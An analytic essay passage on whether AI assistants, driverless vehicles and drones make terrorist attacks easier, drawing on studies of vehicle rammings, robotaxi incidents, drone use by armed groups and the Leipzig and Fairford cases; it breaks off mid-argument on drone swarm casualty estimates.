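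Wells's finding is over a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since. It also addresses only whether AI lets terrorists do something new. Plots would become harder to detect even if an assistant told a plotter only what a knowledgeable friend could have told him, because the friend would then never hear of the plot and could not report it.

A plotter who uses an AI assistant instead of accomplices has fewer people who might report him, but the company that runs the assistant may detect him. A commercial assistant runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can keep the conversations, screen them for threats and pass them to the police. It can check far more conversations than any informant could attend. But it knows little about the person typing, and a question about explosives may come from a novelist or a chemistry student. A mother who has watched her son change over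 several months has better evidence. How much warning providers give will depend on how long they keep records, how closely they check them and how readily they call the police. They can give this warning only for assistants they can monitor.

Most plotters who approach an informant probably want explosives, a gun or a partner as well as advice. The UFC plotters allegedly looked for a drone operator and someone who could make explosives, and the Justice Department's announcements of the charges mention no AI assistant. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, to take over some of the work between planning and attack. They think the physical part, getting a device to its target, is the least developed. An agent that ordered equipment would spare its user a conversation with an accomplice, but the seller would still have a record of the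 order.

### Finding the attacker afterwards

An attacker with a rifle or a truck is usually still at the scene when the police arrive, but one who sends a machine may be far away. He has to steer a remote-controlled machine while it is moving, and an autonomous one requires even less of his involvement. If he escapes, he can attack again, which raises the attempt rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker continues until the police catch him. If each attack has a 90% chance of leading to his arrest, he will make 1.1 attacks on average. If the chance is 30%, he will make 3.3, so the same number of attackers produces three times as many attacks.

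Attackers could put distance between themselves and their victims long before drones. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted or planted his bombs. *Law Enforcement Intelligence* (Carter, 2012) recounts that his attacks ran from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He worked alone, and for most of that time the physical evidence did not lead to him. His brother was still able to identify him, but only after nearly two decades, by recognising the ideas in his published manifesto.

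The killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in Manhattan in December 2024 shows what evidence investigators could lose if an attacker stayed away from the scene. When the gunman, Luigi Mangione, pleaded guilty, prosecutors cited video of the shooting and the escape, DNA from the scene, shell casings, the recovered pistol and his notebook, according to CBS News' *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty in federal case*. The video and the DNA existed because he was there. An attacker who used a machine from a distance might have left neither, but he could still have kept a notebook, and investigators would have had the remains of the machine to trace.

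A machine has a history of purchases, deliveries and repairs, and each may connect it to a person. In the UFC case, investigators allege they found a 3D printer meant for making drones and a $100 phone-app payment for petrol to pick up the drone operator. Destroying such records can itself lead to charges. CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event* reports that prosecutors accuse another man of trying to destroy evidence by deleting his Signal account after agents visited him. As equipment replaces people, investigations will depend more on such records, and on whether sellers have to keep or report them.

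None of this deters an attacker who expects to die, but it matters to people who want to go home afterwards. The UFC plotters allegedly discussed escape routes and a safe house. A good chance of arrest within weeks gives a group like that a reason to hesitate, even if using a machine removes every danger at the scene.

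## Automated transport: driverless vehicles as a danger and as a safeguard

An attacker who drives into a crowd needs no explosives and usually no accomplices, but he has to be in the vehicle. If software drove it, he could be somewhere else. Whether that would lead to more attacks depends on what limits such attacks now, and the record of attacks by human drivers offers some evidence about this.

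### Attacks with human drivers

The fullest count of vehicle attacks is in *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025), from the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University in California. It lists 270 attacks worldwide between 2013 and July 2025, which killed 480 people. The list covers deliberate attacks on the general public whatever the motive, and most were not terrorism. In developed countries, drivers who seemed mentally disturbed, or whose motives remain unknown, carried out 77 per cent of the attacks since 1964 but caused only 37 per cent of the deaths. The average ideologically motivated attack therefore killed nearly six times as many people as the average attack by these drivers.

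Much of that difference comes from one attack in Nice on 14 July 2016, when a man drove a truck through a holiday crowd and killed 86 people. Excluding Nice and the Berlin Christmas market attack that December, which killed 12, vehicle attacks in developed countries since 2013 have killed one person each on average.

Other counts give higher averages. RAND's *Vehicular Terrorism* (2017), also by Jenkins, found about 40 attacks since 2000, with a median of one death, and notes that the search may have missed minor attacks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) counts only terrorist attacks but includes some car bombings.

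| Count | Period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2000 to August 2017 | about 40 | 167 | 4.2 |
| Jenkins and Butterworth, all countries | 2013 to July 2025 | 270 | 480 | 1.8 |
| Jenkins and Butterworth, developed countries | 2013 to July 2025 | 156 | 251 | 1.6 |
| Counter Extremism Project | 2006 to July 2026 | at least 99 | at least 270 | 2.7 |

Vehicle rammings cluster, apparently because one attack inspires another. They peaked in 2017 and 2018, with more than 60 deaths in each year, and killed 19 people in the first nine months of 2019, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Vehicle Ramming Attacks Fall in 2019* (2019). Jenkins and Butterworth find that rammings have risen slightly in developed countries since 2013. Terrorist rammings have held steady across these countries as a group but have increased in the United States, where the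 New Orleans attack of January 2025 was the deadliest so far.

In July 2026 a man drove a van into a crowd near Berlin's Pride festival. PBS's *Suspect in deadly Berlin Pride attack is killed in confrontation with police* (2026) reports one dead and 29 injured. A month later a driver killed two people at a bus stop in Caen, in northern France. Tastan Sevinc's *2 killed, 10 injured when driver deliberately plows into pedestrians* (2026) reports that the authorities were not treating that attack as terrorism. A person drove the vehicle in both attacks, and in the earlier 2026 attacks that the Counter Extremism Project describes.

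### What holds drivers back

Jenkins and Butterworth ask why vehicle rammings have not multiplied as airline hijackings once did, since almost anyone can get a car. Hijackings rose from 28 in 1968 to 84 in 1969, and none of the 225 hijackers in those two years died. In 1972, 21 of 120 hijackers died, and hijackings then fell steeply. Ramming is more dangerous for the attacker than hijacking was even in 1972. Of the 350 people who took part in the 324 rammings in the full database, 96 died, or about 27 per cent, and the others could expect a long prison sentence. If fear of death or prison keeps rammings rare, a vehicle that needs nobody inside might remove the main restraint.

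The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. The United States began screening every airline passenger in January 1973, so hijackings might have fallen even if hijackers had not started dying. Many drivers in ramming attacks were in a mental crisis and may not have weighed the risk.

The deadliest attackers also seem to be the least afraid of dying, so a driverless car would offer them little. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) found that confirmed and possible suicide attackers carried out 17 per cent of vehicle rammings but caused 44 per cent of the deaths, nearly four times as many deaths per attack as other drivers caused.

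A driverless car would save hardly any labour either, since 350 attackers carried out the 324 attacks, barely more than one each. This means that *n* in the formula for keeping a secret is already about one. The car's appeal would be to attackers who want to get away, and nobody knows how many of those are now deterred by the risk of being caught or killed.

### Islamic State and the Sheffield trial

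Warnings that terrorists were working on driverless vehicles date mostly from 2016. The Detroit Bureau reported that Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the Finnish security company F-Secure, told a conference there was "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was "building cars that drive themselves". Jamie Shea, a NATO official, said that the group's technicians in Raqqa wanted such cars to replace suicide drivers, but Autoblog (2016) noted that few details accompanied the claim.

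Two years later the claim reappeared in a weaker form. Black (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, cited F-Secure's evidence that the group was considering using self-driving cars for rammings as well as bombings, which is far short of building such weapons. Black also reported that the FBI expected the technology to bring police new opportunities as well as new threats.

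The best public evidence of terrorist work on driverless vehicles involves remote control, which is simpler than autonomy and still requires an operator for each car. HuffPost UK's *Islamic State Experts Modify Missiles And Build Remote-Controlled Car Bombs* describes footage, obtained by Sky News, of Islamic State technicians testing car bombs with no driver inside.

In December 2017, British police arrested Farhad Salah, an Iraqi Kurd seeking asylum, over a plot of this kind. The Independent's *Man who plotted terrorist attack using explosive driverless car jailed* reports that a week earlier he had told a Facebook contact he was looking for a way to carry out a "martyrdom operation with cars without driver", and that only "the programme" was missing. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. The jury at his retrial in Sheffield convicted him of preparing acts of terrorism, and the judge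 sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Salah's conviction establishes that he was preparing an attack, but not that he could have built a driverless car. Prosecutors said he had begun testing small explosive devices and meant to put one in a remote-controlled vehicle. Police never identified a target, and the head of counter-terrorism policing in the region called the driverless part of the plan "aspirational". Neither jury reached a verdict on his co-defendant, Andy Star. The Basildon Standard reports that the court recorded a verdict of not guilty instead of trying him a third time.

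Salah said he lacked the software. He had found nobody to supply it and had told at least one other person about the plan. His case fits the earlier argument about scarce engineers.

Salah's plan and the Islamic State tests both involved bombs, and a driverless car does not help an attacker make or buy explosives unnoticed. Rammings are common because they need no explosives, but no public evidence so far suggests that a terrorist has come close to carrying one out with a driverless car.

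### A car that will not hit people

Companies that make driverless cars put much of their effort into keeping the cars from hitting people. A 2017 RAND commentary suggested that manufacturers could program autonomous vehicles so that nobody could use them as weapons, but added that the vehicles might be prone to hacking.

Robotaxis, driverless cars hired through an app, already behave somewhat like this. San Francisco Download (2026) reports that a man punched at the windows of a Waymo robotaxi for six minutes while Doug Fulop and two companions sat inside. The car did not leave until the man had stepped back and its sensors registered a clear path. Many human drivers would have tried to get away sooner. Fulop complained, with some reason, that the policy left them trapped, but the same policy would make the car a very poor weapon against a crowd.

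Robotaxis also produce evidence. In July 2026, two teenagers in California allegedly pretended to carry out drive-by shootings from a Waymo with a toy gun. According to Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026), the car stopped, placed an emergency call and stayed there until police came. Michigan Public (2026) reports on teenage passengers whom police had released to their parents, and quotes a statement that possible charges depended on the video from inside the vehicle.

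The same recording worries people who have done nothing wrong. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Michigan Public that people think a car is private when they are alone in it. How useful the video is as evidence, and how much privacy passengers give up, will depend on how long a company keeps it and when it hands it to the police.

### Who controls the vehicle

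Both arguments, the worry about an absent driver and the hope for a car that refuses to cooperate, depend on who controls the vehicle.

Driver assistance in a privately owned car leaves the owner in charge, so it neither replaces an attacker nor reliably stops one. It may brake for a pedestrian, but manufacturers design it for drivers who make mistakes. Investigators can trace the car through its registration, and its computers may hold a record of speed and braking. According to Black, the FBI was concerned that a self-driving car would leave fugitives free to shoot at the officers chasing them. That would make a chase more dangerous, but the fugitives would still be in the car.

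A private car that could drive with nobody inside would be a bigger change, because its owner could send it somewhere without a company supervising the trip. Its registration would still identify the owner, but not the attacker if the car were stolen. Of the vehicles discussed here, this would come closest to what Salah wanted.

A robotaxi passenger controls little more than the destination. The company owns the car, supervises it and can take it out of service. It also knows which account made the booking and where the car went, and the interior cameras help show who was actually inside. Almost any other vehicle would be better for an attacker who hoped to stay anonymous. Even so, Fox News reports that a burglary suspect in San Francisco used a Waymo as his getaway car.

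Booking records and camera footage matter most when someone tries to send a dangerous object in an otherwise empty car. Software that avoids hitting pedestrians would not prevent this kind of attack, but the attacker would have had to book the trip and load the car in view of its cameras. This would leave evidence from the starting point even if he never went to the scene.

If an outsider took over the company's control system, most of these safeguards would fail at once. The records would implicate innocent passengers, while the person responsible might be in another country and have no account. The company would be responsible for preventing the attack, since no passenger or police officer could foresee it.

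Thousands of driverless cars can acquire the same fault at once, which does not happen with human drivers. ThreatCluster's *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due to Flooding Software Glitch* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in 2026 after one of them drove into a flooded lane, because all of them had the same software flaw. The incident was an accident and hurt nobody.

Fleets also depend on people outside the cars. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, help when a car's system runs into difficulty, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). Senators from both parties were alarmed, and their concerns included security as well as road safety. Waymo replied that these workers must hold a driving licence and that it reviews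 their driving records, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). This reply doesn't address the security concern.

Remote workers advise the cars but don't steer them, so an intruder with access to their system would not necessarily be able to run anyone over. The size of a fleet also doesn't predict how many people a takeover would kill, because the cars are spread over several cities and many would be parked or empty. Still, a compromised fleet is the one case here in which a single attacker could misuse many vehicles together. Compromising one would require skills that ramming attackers have never needed, and a government's hackers are more likely to have them than a lone extremist.

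### Robotaxis in real emergencies

Robotaxis have been involved in several violent incidents, though nobody used one as a weapon in those described here. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators vandalised five empty Waymos and set three of them on fire. The company suspended its service downtown and withdrew its cars (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo's vehicles*). A single company can therefore withdraw its whole fleet from a district, which nobody can do with private cars.

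Setting up a restricted zone quickly is harder. AllMind AI's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene* describes a robotaxi that drove through a standoff in Los Angeles, where police vehicles had not blocked the way. The police there have a 24-hour hotline to Waymo, but a restricted zone works only after someone tells the company about it.

In March 2026, a gunman in Austin killed two people and wounded 14 in an attack that the FBI examined for a possible link to terrorism. A robotaxi briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Particle News' *Video shows Waymo robotaxi briefly blocking ambulance during Austin mass shooting response* reports that an officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system and had it moved into a garage. Other medics had reached the victims within a minute of the call. The episode is mildly encouraging about remote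 control by the company, but less encouraging about how the cars behave before anyone intervenes.

Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) describes a prank that brought fifty robotaxis to one street. It also reports a call for lawmakers to treat cybersecurity as a primary consideration, since every connected vehicle adds some risk.

### Barriers, hire checks and the bill in Congress

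Physical barriers work the same way whether a person or a computer is driving. Public gatherings and pedestrian streets accounted for 29 per cent of the attacks in developed countries since 2013 but 77 per cent of the deaths, so Jenkins and Butterworth recommend concentrating protection there. RAND's commentary was more doubtful, arguing that barriers are costly and disruptive and that a determined attacker may go elsewhere. That objection is stronger against protecting every pavement in a city than against protecting a parade.

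Checks on people who hire vehicles have a similar logic. Jenkins and Butterworth report in *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* (2025) that rented vehicles were used in only 7 per cent of attacks in developed countries but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the deaths, partly because renting is a sign of planning. The Nice attack caused a large share of those deaths. RAND suggested that hire companies could look for unusual bookings, as airlines do with passengers, but pointed out that attackers can use their own vehicles. In the 2019 study, 71 per cent of attackers used a vehicle that belonged to them or their family.

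American lawmakers have so far asked mainly for information. The House of Representatives passed the Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act of 2025 by 400 votes to 15 on 17 November 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025). The bill would give the department 180 days to write a classified report on the threat, with a public summary (PolicySoup, 2025). Jenkins and Butterworth note that the report would have to cover autonomous vehicles and driver assistance. The bill would not itself put up barriers or set a security standard for fleets.

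The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its homeland security committee. LegiScan's *US HB1608* (2025) still listed it there in September 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### While people still drive

Robotaxis are spreading quickly. Fortune reports that Waymo is in 11 large American cities and Tesla's Cybercab in at least seven. But ordinary cars remain everywhere, and after the New Orleans attack the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned that attackers like vehicles because they are "easy to acquire" (USA Today, *FBI warns of potential copycat vehicle ramming after deadly New Orleans attack*). As long as ordinary cars are easy to get, someone who wants to ram a crowd has little reason to try to misuse a robotaxi. Robotaxis' safe driving therefore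 protects few people, because the attacker will use another vehicle.

The protection would grow if private cars were also designed to avoid hitting people, but attacks would probably fall faster than deaths. In developed countries, 100 attacks kill 160 people on average. On Jenkins and Butterworth's figures, seven of those attacks involve rented vehicles and cause about 96 of the deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all other cars could not be used this way, and that impulsive attackers use whatever car they have while those who plan ahead still manage to rent one that can hit people. Attacks would then fall from 100 to about 54, but deaths only from 160 to 128.

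Driverless technology probably lowers the risk of ordinary rammings a little, and by more as older cars disappear. It could save far more lives by preventing road accidents. Jenkins and Butterworth put pedestrian deaths in the United States at more than 7,000 a year. A 1 per cent cut would save about 70 people annually, whereas vehicle attacks there killed 56 people in the twelve and a half years to July 2025.

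The danger of a compromised fleet grows with every car that joins it. Past ramming attacks give no basis for estimating how likely a fleet is to be compromised, and it is only slightly reassuring that this has not happened while fleets were small. Companies and regulators will find it easier to set security rules now, with a few thousand robotaxis on the road, than after cities have come to depend on them.

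## Automated targeting: what armed groups have done with drones

No terrorist is publicly known to have attacked anyone with a driverless car, but armed groups have been attacking people with drones for about ten years. In almost all the drone attacks whose details are public, a person steered the drone or chose its destination in advance, so these attacks are good evidence of what simple drones can do for a terrorist but much weaker evidence about autonomous ones.

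### Four tasks that software can take over

Navigating, following a target that someone has chosen, recognising a target, and coordinating with other drones are separate tasks, and a drone that can do one of them by itself may need a person for the rest of the attack.

Armies rely on software to navigate long-range attack drones, which can fly hundreds of kilometres to a location entered before take-off. Russia launched more than a thousand of these at Ukraine every month between September 2024 and February 2025. They need no pilot, but they are pre-programmed rather than autonomous. The Houthis in Yemen fly similar drones with Iran's help, and Hamas used 35 that it had made itself on 7 October 2023. The thirteen armed drones sent against two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 were also pre-programmed, if Russia's defence ministry described them correctly.

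Target-following software takes over late in the flight, after the pilot marks a target such as a vehicle on his screen. The drone then keeps heading for it even if the pilot loses contact. Armies want this because jamming often cuts the radio link. By 2025 a growing share of the small attack drones in Ukraine could do it, and the drones in Operation Spiderweb had it as a backup. The basic ability is not secret or rare, since some civilian camera drones follow cyclists in much the same way, but there is no well-documented case of a terrorist group using it in an attack.

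A drone with automated targeting searches its camera feed for a type of object, such as a tank, and selects one without human input. Some Ukrainian manufacturers make drones that can find, choose and attack targets in this way. It is unclear how often soldiers use this capability, and as of 2025 people still piloted the vast majority of drones in the war in Ukraine. No terrorist group has publicly demonstrated a weapon of this kind.

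Coordination between drones was the last of these capabilities to appear, even in armies. In the first years of the war in Ukraine, drones with different jobs often worked together, one watching while another attacked, but people passed the information between them. By late 2025 some Ukrainian units had started using software that let a handful of drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves. These were swarms in the strict sense, though very small ones. The word "swarm" also appears in accounts of Islamic State and Syrian rebel groups, but there it means many drones in the air at once, and there is no sign that those drones coordinated with each other.

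Automating these tasks saves very different amounts of labour. The fan-out formula depends on how long a drone can be left alone, and navigation takes up most of a flight, so automating it frees the pilot for most of that time. Automated target following saves the pilot work only in the last moments. Automated recognition could remove the need for a pilot altogether, but it has the least evidence of use outside armies.

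The absence of autonomous drones from terrorist attacks so far may reflect what the attackers needed as much as what they could build. Armies turned to automation largely because their enemies jam radio links on a huge scale, and insurgents in the Sahel or north-western Pakistan face far less jamming.

### From Hezbollah's first flights to Islamic State

Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2025), who study how terrorists adopt technology, describe the history of terrorist drones as long plateaus broken by short bursts of change. They borrow the idea from "punctuated equilibrium" in evolutionary biology, in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

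The first plateau runs from the 1990s to 2014. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, learned about drones from Israel's use of them against it. In 1992, an Israeli drone guided the airstrike that killed Hezbollah's leader. Five years later, Hezbollah fighters reportedly used video intercepted from Israeli drones to plan an ambush that killed 12 Israeli soldiers. Hezbollah flew its own drone over northern Israel in 2004, with Iranian help. It launched at least three during the 2006 war, and Israel shot them all down.

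Groups and individuals with less support achieved less with drones. Hamas had talked about model aircraft since at least 2003, but Palestinian security forces broke up one of its drone plots in 2013, after the test flights, and Israel shot down the drones Hamas sent in 2014. In the United States, Rezwan Ferdaus planned to attack federal buildings with remote-controlled aircraft, but the FBI arrested him in 2011 before he could carry out the plan.

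Islamic State broke the pattern by using drones without state support between 2014 and 2018. It bought commercial drones and first used them as cameras, for example to scout a Syrian air base before capturing it in August 2014. It then used them to direct artillery and suicide drivers, and finally to drop small bombs. At its peak, it carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said the group flew 70 drones within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul in early 2017, with as many as 12 overhead at once.

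Those numbers took a great deal of organisation. The group's drone unit standardised its munitions and could draw on the factories and universities of the cities it governed. It bought through front companies, one of which handled more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions in the first half of 2016. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage doubt that many other groups could repeat this, which seems right. A cell of five people could buy the same drones, but it would not have the factories, universities or front companies.

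The results were also modest for such an effort. The drones frightened Iraqi troops and slowed them down but did little serious damage, and American jamming stopped many of them. Most of the targets were soldiers, however, so these results are weak evidence of what drones would do to unprotected civilians.

### The plateau that included Homs

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage identify a second plateau from 2018 to 2024. Other groups copied Islamic State's methods but mostly didn't develop them further. Al-Shabaab in Somalia and Kenya, al-Qaeda's Sahel affiliate and Islamic State's own branches in Africa used drones mainly to watch soldiers and plan assaults. Islamic State West Africa Province, the branch around Lake Chad, then began to arm its drones. In December 2024 it attacked a Nigerian army base in Borno State with drones carrying grenades and wounded several soldiers.

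The armed groups in the African cases had plenty of fighters and used drones to make them more effective rather than to replace them. Hamas did the same on 7 October 2023. Its small drones knocked out surveillance posts along the Gaza border, which helped its gunmen get through, and the gunmen did most of the killing. Counting only the people killed by drones would miss nearly all of what the drones contributed to the attack.

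On 5 October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in the Syrian city of Homs, while families were celebrating with the new officers. At least 112 people died. The Syrian government blamed foreign-backed terrorists, but nobody claimed the attack, and the perpetrator is still unknown.

Homs shows that drones can kill more than a hundred people in a single attack. If a rebel group was responsible, this was a mass-casualty attack by a non-state armed group, and one of the worst anywhere that year. If a government sent the drones, or supplied them and trained the crews, the attack is little evidence of what such a group can do alone. There is no reliable public account of how the drones were guided, so the attack is not evidence for or against autonomy.

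An attack on this scale during a plateau is also awkward for the theory of plateaus. The same years included the Houthis' long-range strikes, which Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage treat as an exception made possible by Iran. Their plateau is best understood as one in technique, since groups can keep using the same kind of drone while attacks and deaths rise steeply.

The clearest example of rapid growth is Mexico, where drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, about a hundred times the earlier rate. The cartels have no state sponsor and needed no new technology to expand so fast, but they had money, territory and many members, like the other groups that have used drones heavily. Most of their violence is for profit, so it falls outside the usual meaning of terrorism, although the United States designated several of them as terrorist organisations in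 2025. Their attacks are better evidence of how quickly a method spreads once it works than of how terrorists would use it.

### Why Ukraine might start another burst

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to end the plateau, partly because it has made drones cheap and plentiful. Early in 2024 the Ukrainian army was buying at least 50,000 small attack drones a month for a few hundred dollars each, and by October President Zelenskyy put the country's production capacity at four million drones a year. Drones have also become faster and easier to fly, and they can travel much farther. In July 2024 Ukraine hit an airfield more than 1,700 kilometres from its border.

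Terrorists who can afford cheap drones must still learn to use them. Much of that knowledge is already public, because both armies in the Ukraine war and their supporters discuss and film what they do, and jihadist and far-right networks have been sharing the material online. Knowledge also spreads in person. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of the Syrian government in December 2024. Terrorists have copied governments before. Aircraft hijacking began as a political tactic in Peru in the 1930s, and armed groups adopted it decades later.

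Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage think that groups without territory, a dependable supply chain or government support would struggle to sustain a large drone campaign. They consider a single attack, or a short series using stockpiled drones, more likely. They expect people to keep controlling the drones, as in Ukraine, rather than hand control to a swarm. They also think that individuals would find it hard to turn a commercial drone into a weapon, and that investigators could catch them while they try.

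They also admit that nobody can say when the change will come, which makes the prediction hard to refute. A fair test would be whether groups without a state sponsor start repeatedly doing what Islamic State could not do in 2017. More attacks of the old kind would not be evidence for the prediction.

By that test, the burst has not clearly arrived. In Pakistan, militants around the north-western district of Bannu were using commercial drones by the summer of 2025, when officials counted at least eight attacks in about two and a half months. Khaama Press' *Pakistan Drone Attacks on Peace Jirga Injure 10 in Bannu* reports that on 22 November 2026 two drones struck a meeting of tribal elders and residents about restoring peace. The attack injured ten people, most of them young, and killed nobody. No group immediately claimed it. Drones were used in a similar way in Mosul nine years earlier,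 but the method has now reached places whose police say they lack the equipment to deal with it.

Sudan's civil war gives an idea of how many civilians drones can kill when the supply is steady. *Drones Strike UN Facility and Homes in Khartoum* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that the United Nations confirmed more than 1,630 civilian deaths from drones there from January to October 2026, or over 160 a month, and warned that the true figure is probably higher. The strikes hit markets, hospitals and schools. The war is between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary organisation, and the published total does not divide the deaths between them. Neither side resembles a terrorist cell, so these deaths do not belong in a count of drone terrorism. They do show that cheap drones can be very deadly, despite the small number of terrorist cases.

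### Leipzig: a drone attack without a terrorist group

The most serious recent case in a country at peace was at Leipzig/Halle Airport, a freight hub in eastern Germany. Late on 4 August 2026, an airport employee found a drone carrying an explosive device near the south runway, and police made it safe. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called it a "new quality of danger" (WKNO, *Drone with explosives found at German airport*, 2026). Germany had already had many suspicious drone sightings, but none of an armed drone at an airport.

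The authorities said that passengers and staff had not been in danger, which is a little hard to reconcile with their account of a second flying object apparently hitting a freight aircraft that had just broken off its landing. The plane landed safely in Hannover with slight damage. Three weeks later, Towfigh Nia (2026), in *German investigators find another drone, explosives near Leipzig Airport*, relayed German media reports of a third drone in a nearby field. Investigators believed that the target was a Ukrainian cargo plane used to carry military equipment, and that the attack failed because the bomb was faulty.

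On 1 September Germany formally blamed Russia. Dobrindt said the drone and its explosives matched those used in other Russian operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). Berlin announced it would close a Russian consulate and a cultural centre, and Moscow promised to respond to what it called an "anti-Russian decision". The German government has not published the intelligence behind its conclusion, so outsiders cannot fully verify it.

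Dobrindt also said that the device showed great technical expertise, while those who carried out the plan seemed to be "low-level" agents. If so, whoever organised the attack had divided the labour in a way that few terrorist groups could. Experts elsewhere did the difficult work, and the people on the spot needed little skill and may have known little. A small cell has to find both kinds of people itself. But the failure suggests a weakness in this arrangement, since nobody at the airport could correct the experts' mistakes.

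### Fairford: a drone plot without a drone

There is little public evidence that the alleged plot against RAF Fairford involved drones, though news reports often mention it alongside Leipzig. American bombers used the base, in the west of England, during the war with Iran. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Update on RAF Fairford investigation* (2026) describes three vehicles heading for the base at 12.45 a.m. on 27 September and the arrest of five men in their twenties, but does not mention drones. CBS News' *U.K. charges 2 men arrested over alleged Iran-linked terror plot* reports that officers found petrol in three vans but no explosives. Prosecutors have since charged two men with national security offences, one of them with assisting a foreign intelligence service.

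Hindustan Times' *Suspected Iranian Drone Plot Raises Security Questions at U.K. Bases* reports that the United States flew a dozen bombers out of Fairford after American officials said they had intelligence that Iran was planning to attack them with drones and other devices. It adds that nobody is sure Iran could have carried out such an attack. The British government believes Iran "played a part" in the incident, which the Iranian embassy in London denies.

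On 10 November the US Justice Department charged three men it called Iranian operatives. According to the Straits Times' *US charges three ‘Iranian operatives’ over UK airbase plot*, one of the three allegedly paid a group of men and directed them to drive to the base in vans, some loaded with fuel. This account also doesn't mention a drone. The intelligence and the criminal charges may concern two different plans, or one plan that changed. Until more evidence comes out, Fairford belongs with alleged state-directed plots, and only tentatively with drone attacks.

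At Fairford, a farmer who thought the vans looked suspicious gave the warning. At Leipzig, a member of staff found the drone only once it was inside the airport. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that what people on the spot happen to notice matters a great deal. The farmer might have had nothing to see if the men at Fairford had sent drones from a distance.

### Deaths in countries at peace

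As of early December 2026, no terrorist drone attack is publicly known to have killed anyone in a Western country at peace. None of the 57 people killed by terrorists in the West in 2025 died in a drone attack. The plot against the White House fight in June 2026 allegedly involved drones, but the police stopped it before it was carried out.

Outside war zones, armed groups' drones have killed a small number of people. In January 2022 the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. Two years later a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, near the Syrian border, and the United States blamed militias backed by Iran. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Jordan had a war on its own territory, but both attacks were extensions of wars nearby. The second attack was also on troops, which many people would not call terrorism. Cartels have killed people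 with drones in Mexico as well, mostly for criminal reasons.

| Case | Setting | State support | Control of the drones | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014–2018 | War | None | Mostly pilots | No reliable total |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2022 | Peace at home, war in Yemen | Iran | Long-range drones, probably pre-programmed | 3, in an attack that also used missiles |
| Homs, October 2023 | War | Unknown | Unknown | At least 112 |
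| Jordan, January 2024 | Peace, beside a war | Iran | Not public | 3 |
| Leipzig, August 2026 | Peace | Russia, according to Germany | Not public | 0 |
| Bannu, November 2026 | Insurgency | Unknown | Not public | 0 |

How much comfort should Western countries take from a zero? Suppose that fatal drone attacks by terrorists happen there at a constant average rate of *r* a year, independently of each other. The chance of seeing none in ten years is then

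*e^(−10r)*

which stays above 5 per cent until *r* reaches about 0.3. Ten quiet years, counting roughly from the time Islamic State began dropping bombs from drones, are therefore compatible with an underlying rate of one fatal attack every three or four years. They do count strongly against a rate of one a year or more.

This calculation assumes that the rate has not changed, which Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage dispute. If the war in Ukraine has made such attacks easier, the years before it are a poor guide to the current rate, and the years since are too few to estimate a new one. This method cannot estimate the rate of attacks in which the drone itself selects whom to kill, because there are none on record.

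## Severity: whether many small weapons can kill on a mass scale

Drones killed at least 112 people at Homs in 2023, so a mass-casualty attack with drones is possible. A much stronger claim is that autonomous drones will let a handful of people kill thousands, or even a hundred thousand, in one attack. No recorded drone attack has killed close to that many people, so the claim depends on reasoning about what such weapons could do.

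### The arithmetic of a hundred thousand deaths

The argument that many small weapons can kill on a mass scale reached a wide public in November 2017 through *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In the film, swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) quotes the film's creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". Russell and three colleagues defended the film in January 2018 and called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018).

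Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay for the institute, put numbers to the claim. He defined a weapon of mass destruction as one through which a single person can directly kill many people with very little organisation behind him. Guns and tanks do not qualify, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them. Aguirre then estimated what a death would cost:

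*cost per death = price of one weapon × delivery factor ÷ share of weapons that kill someone*

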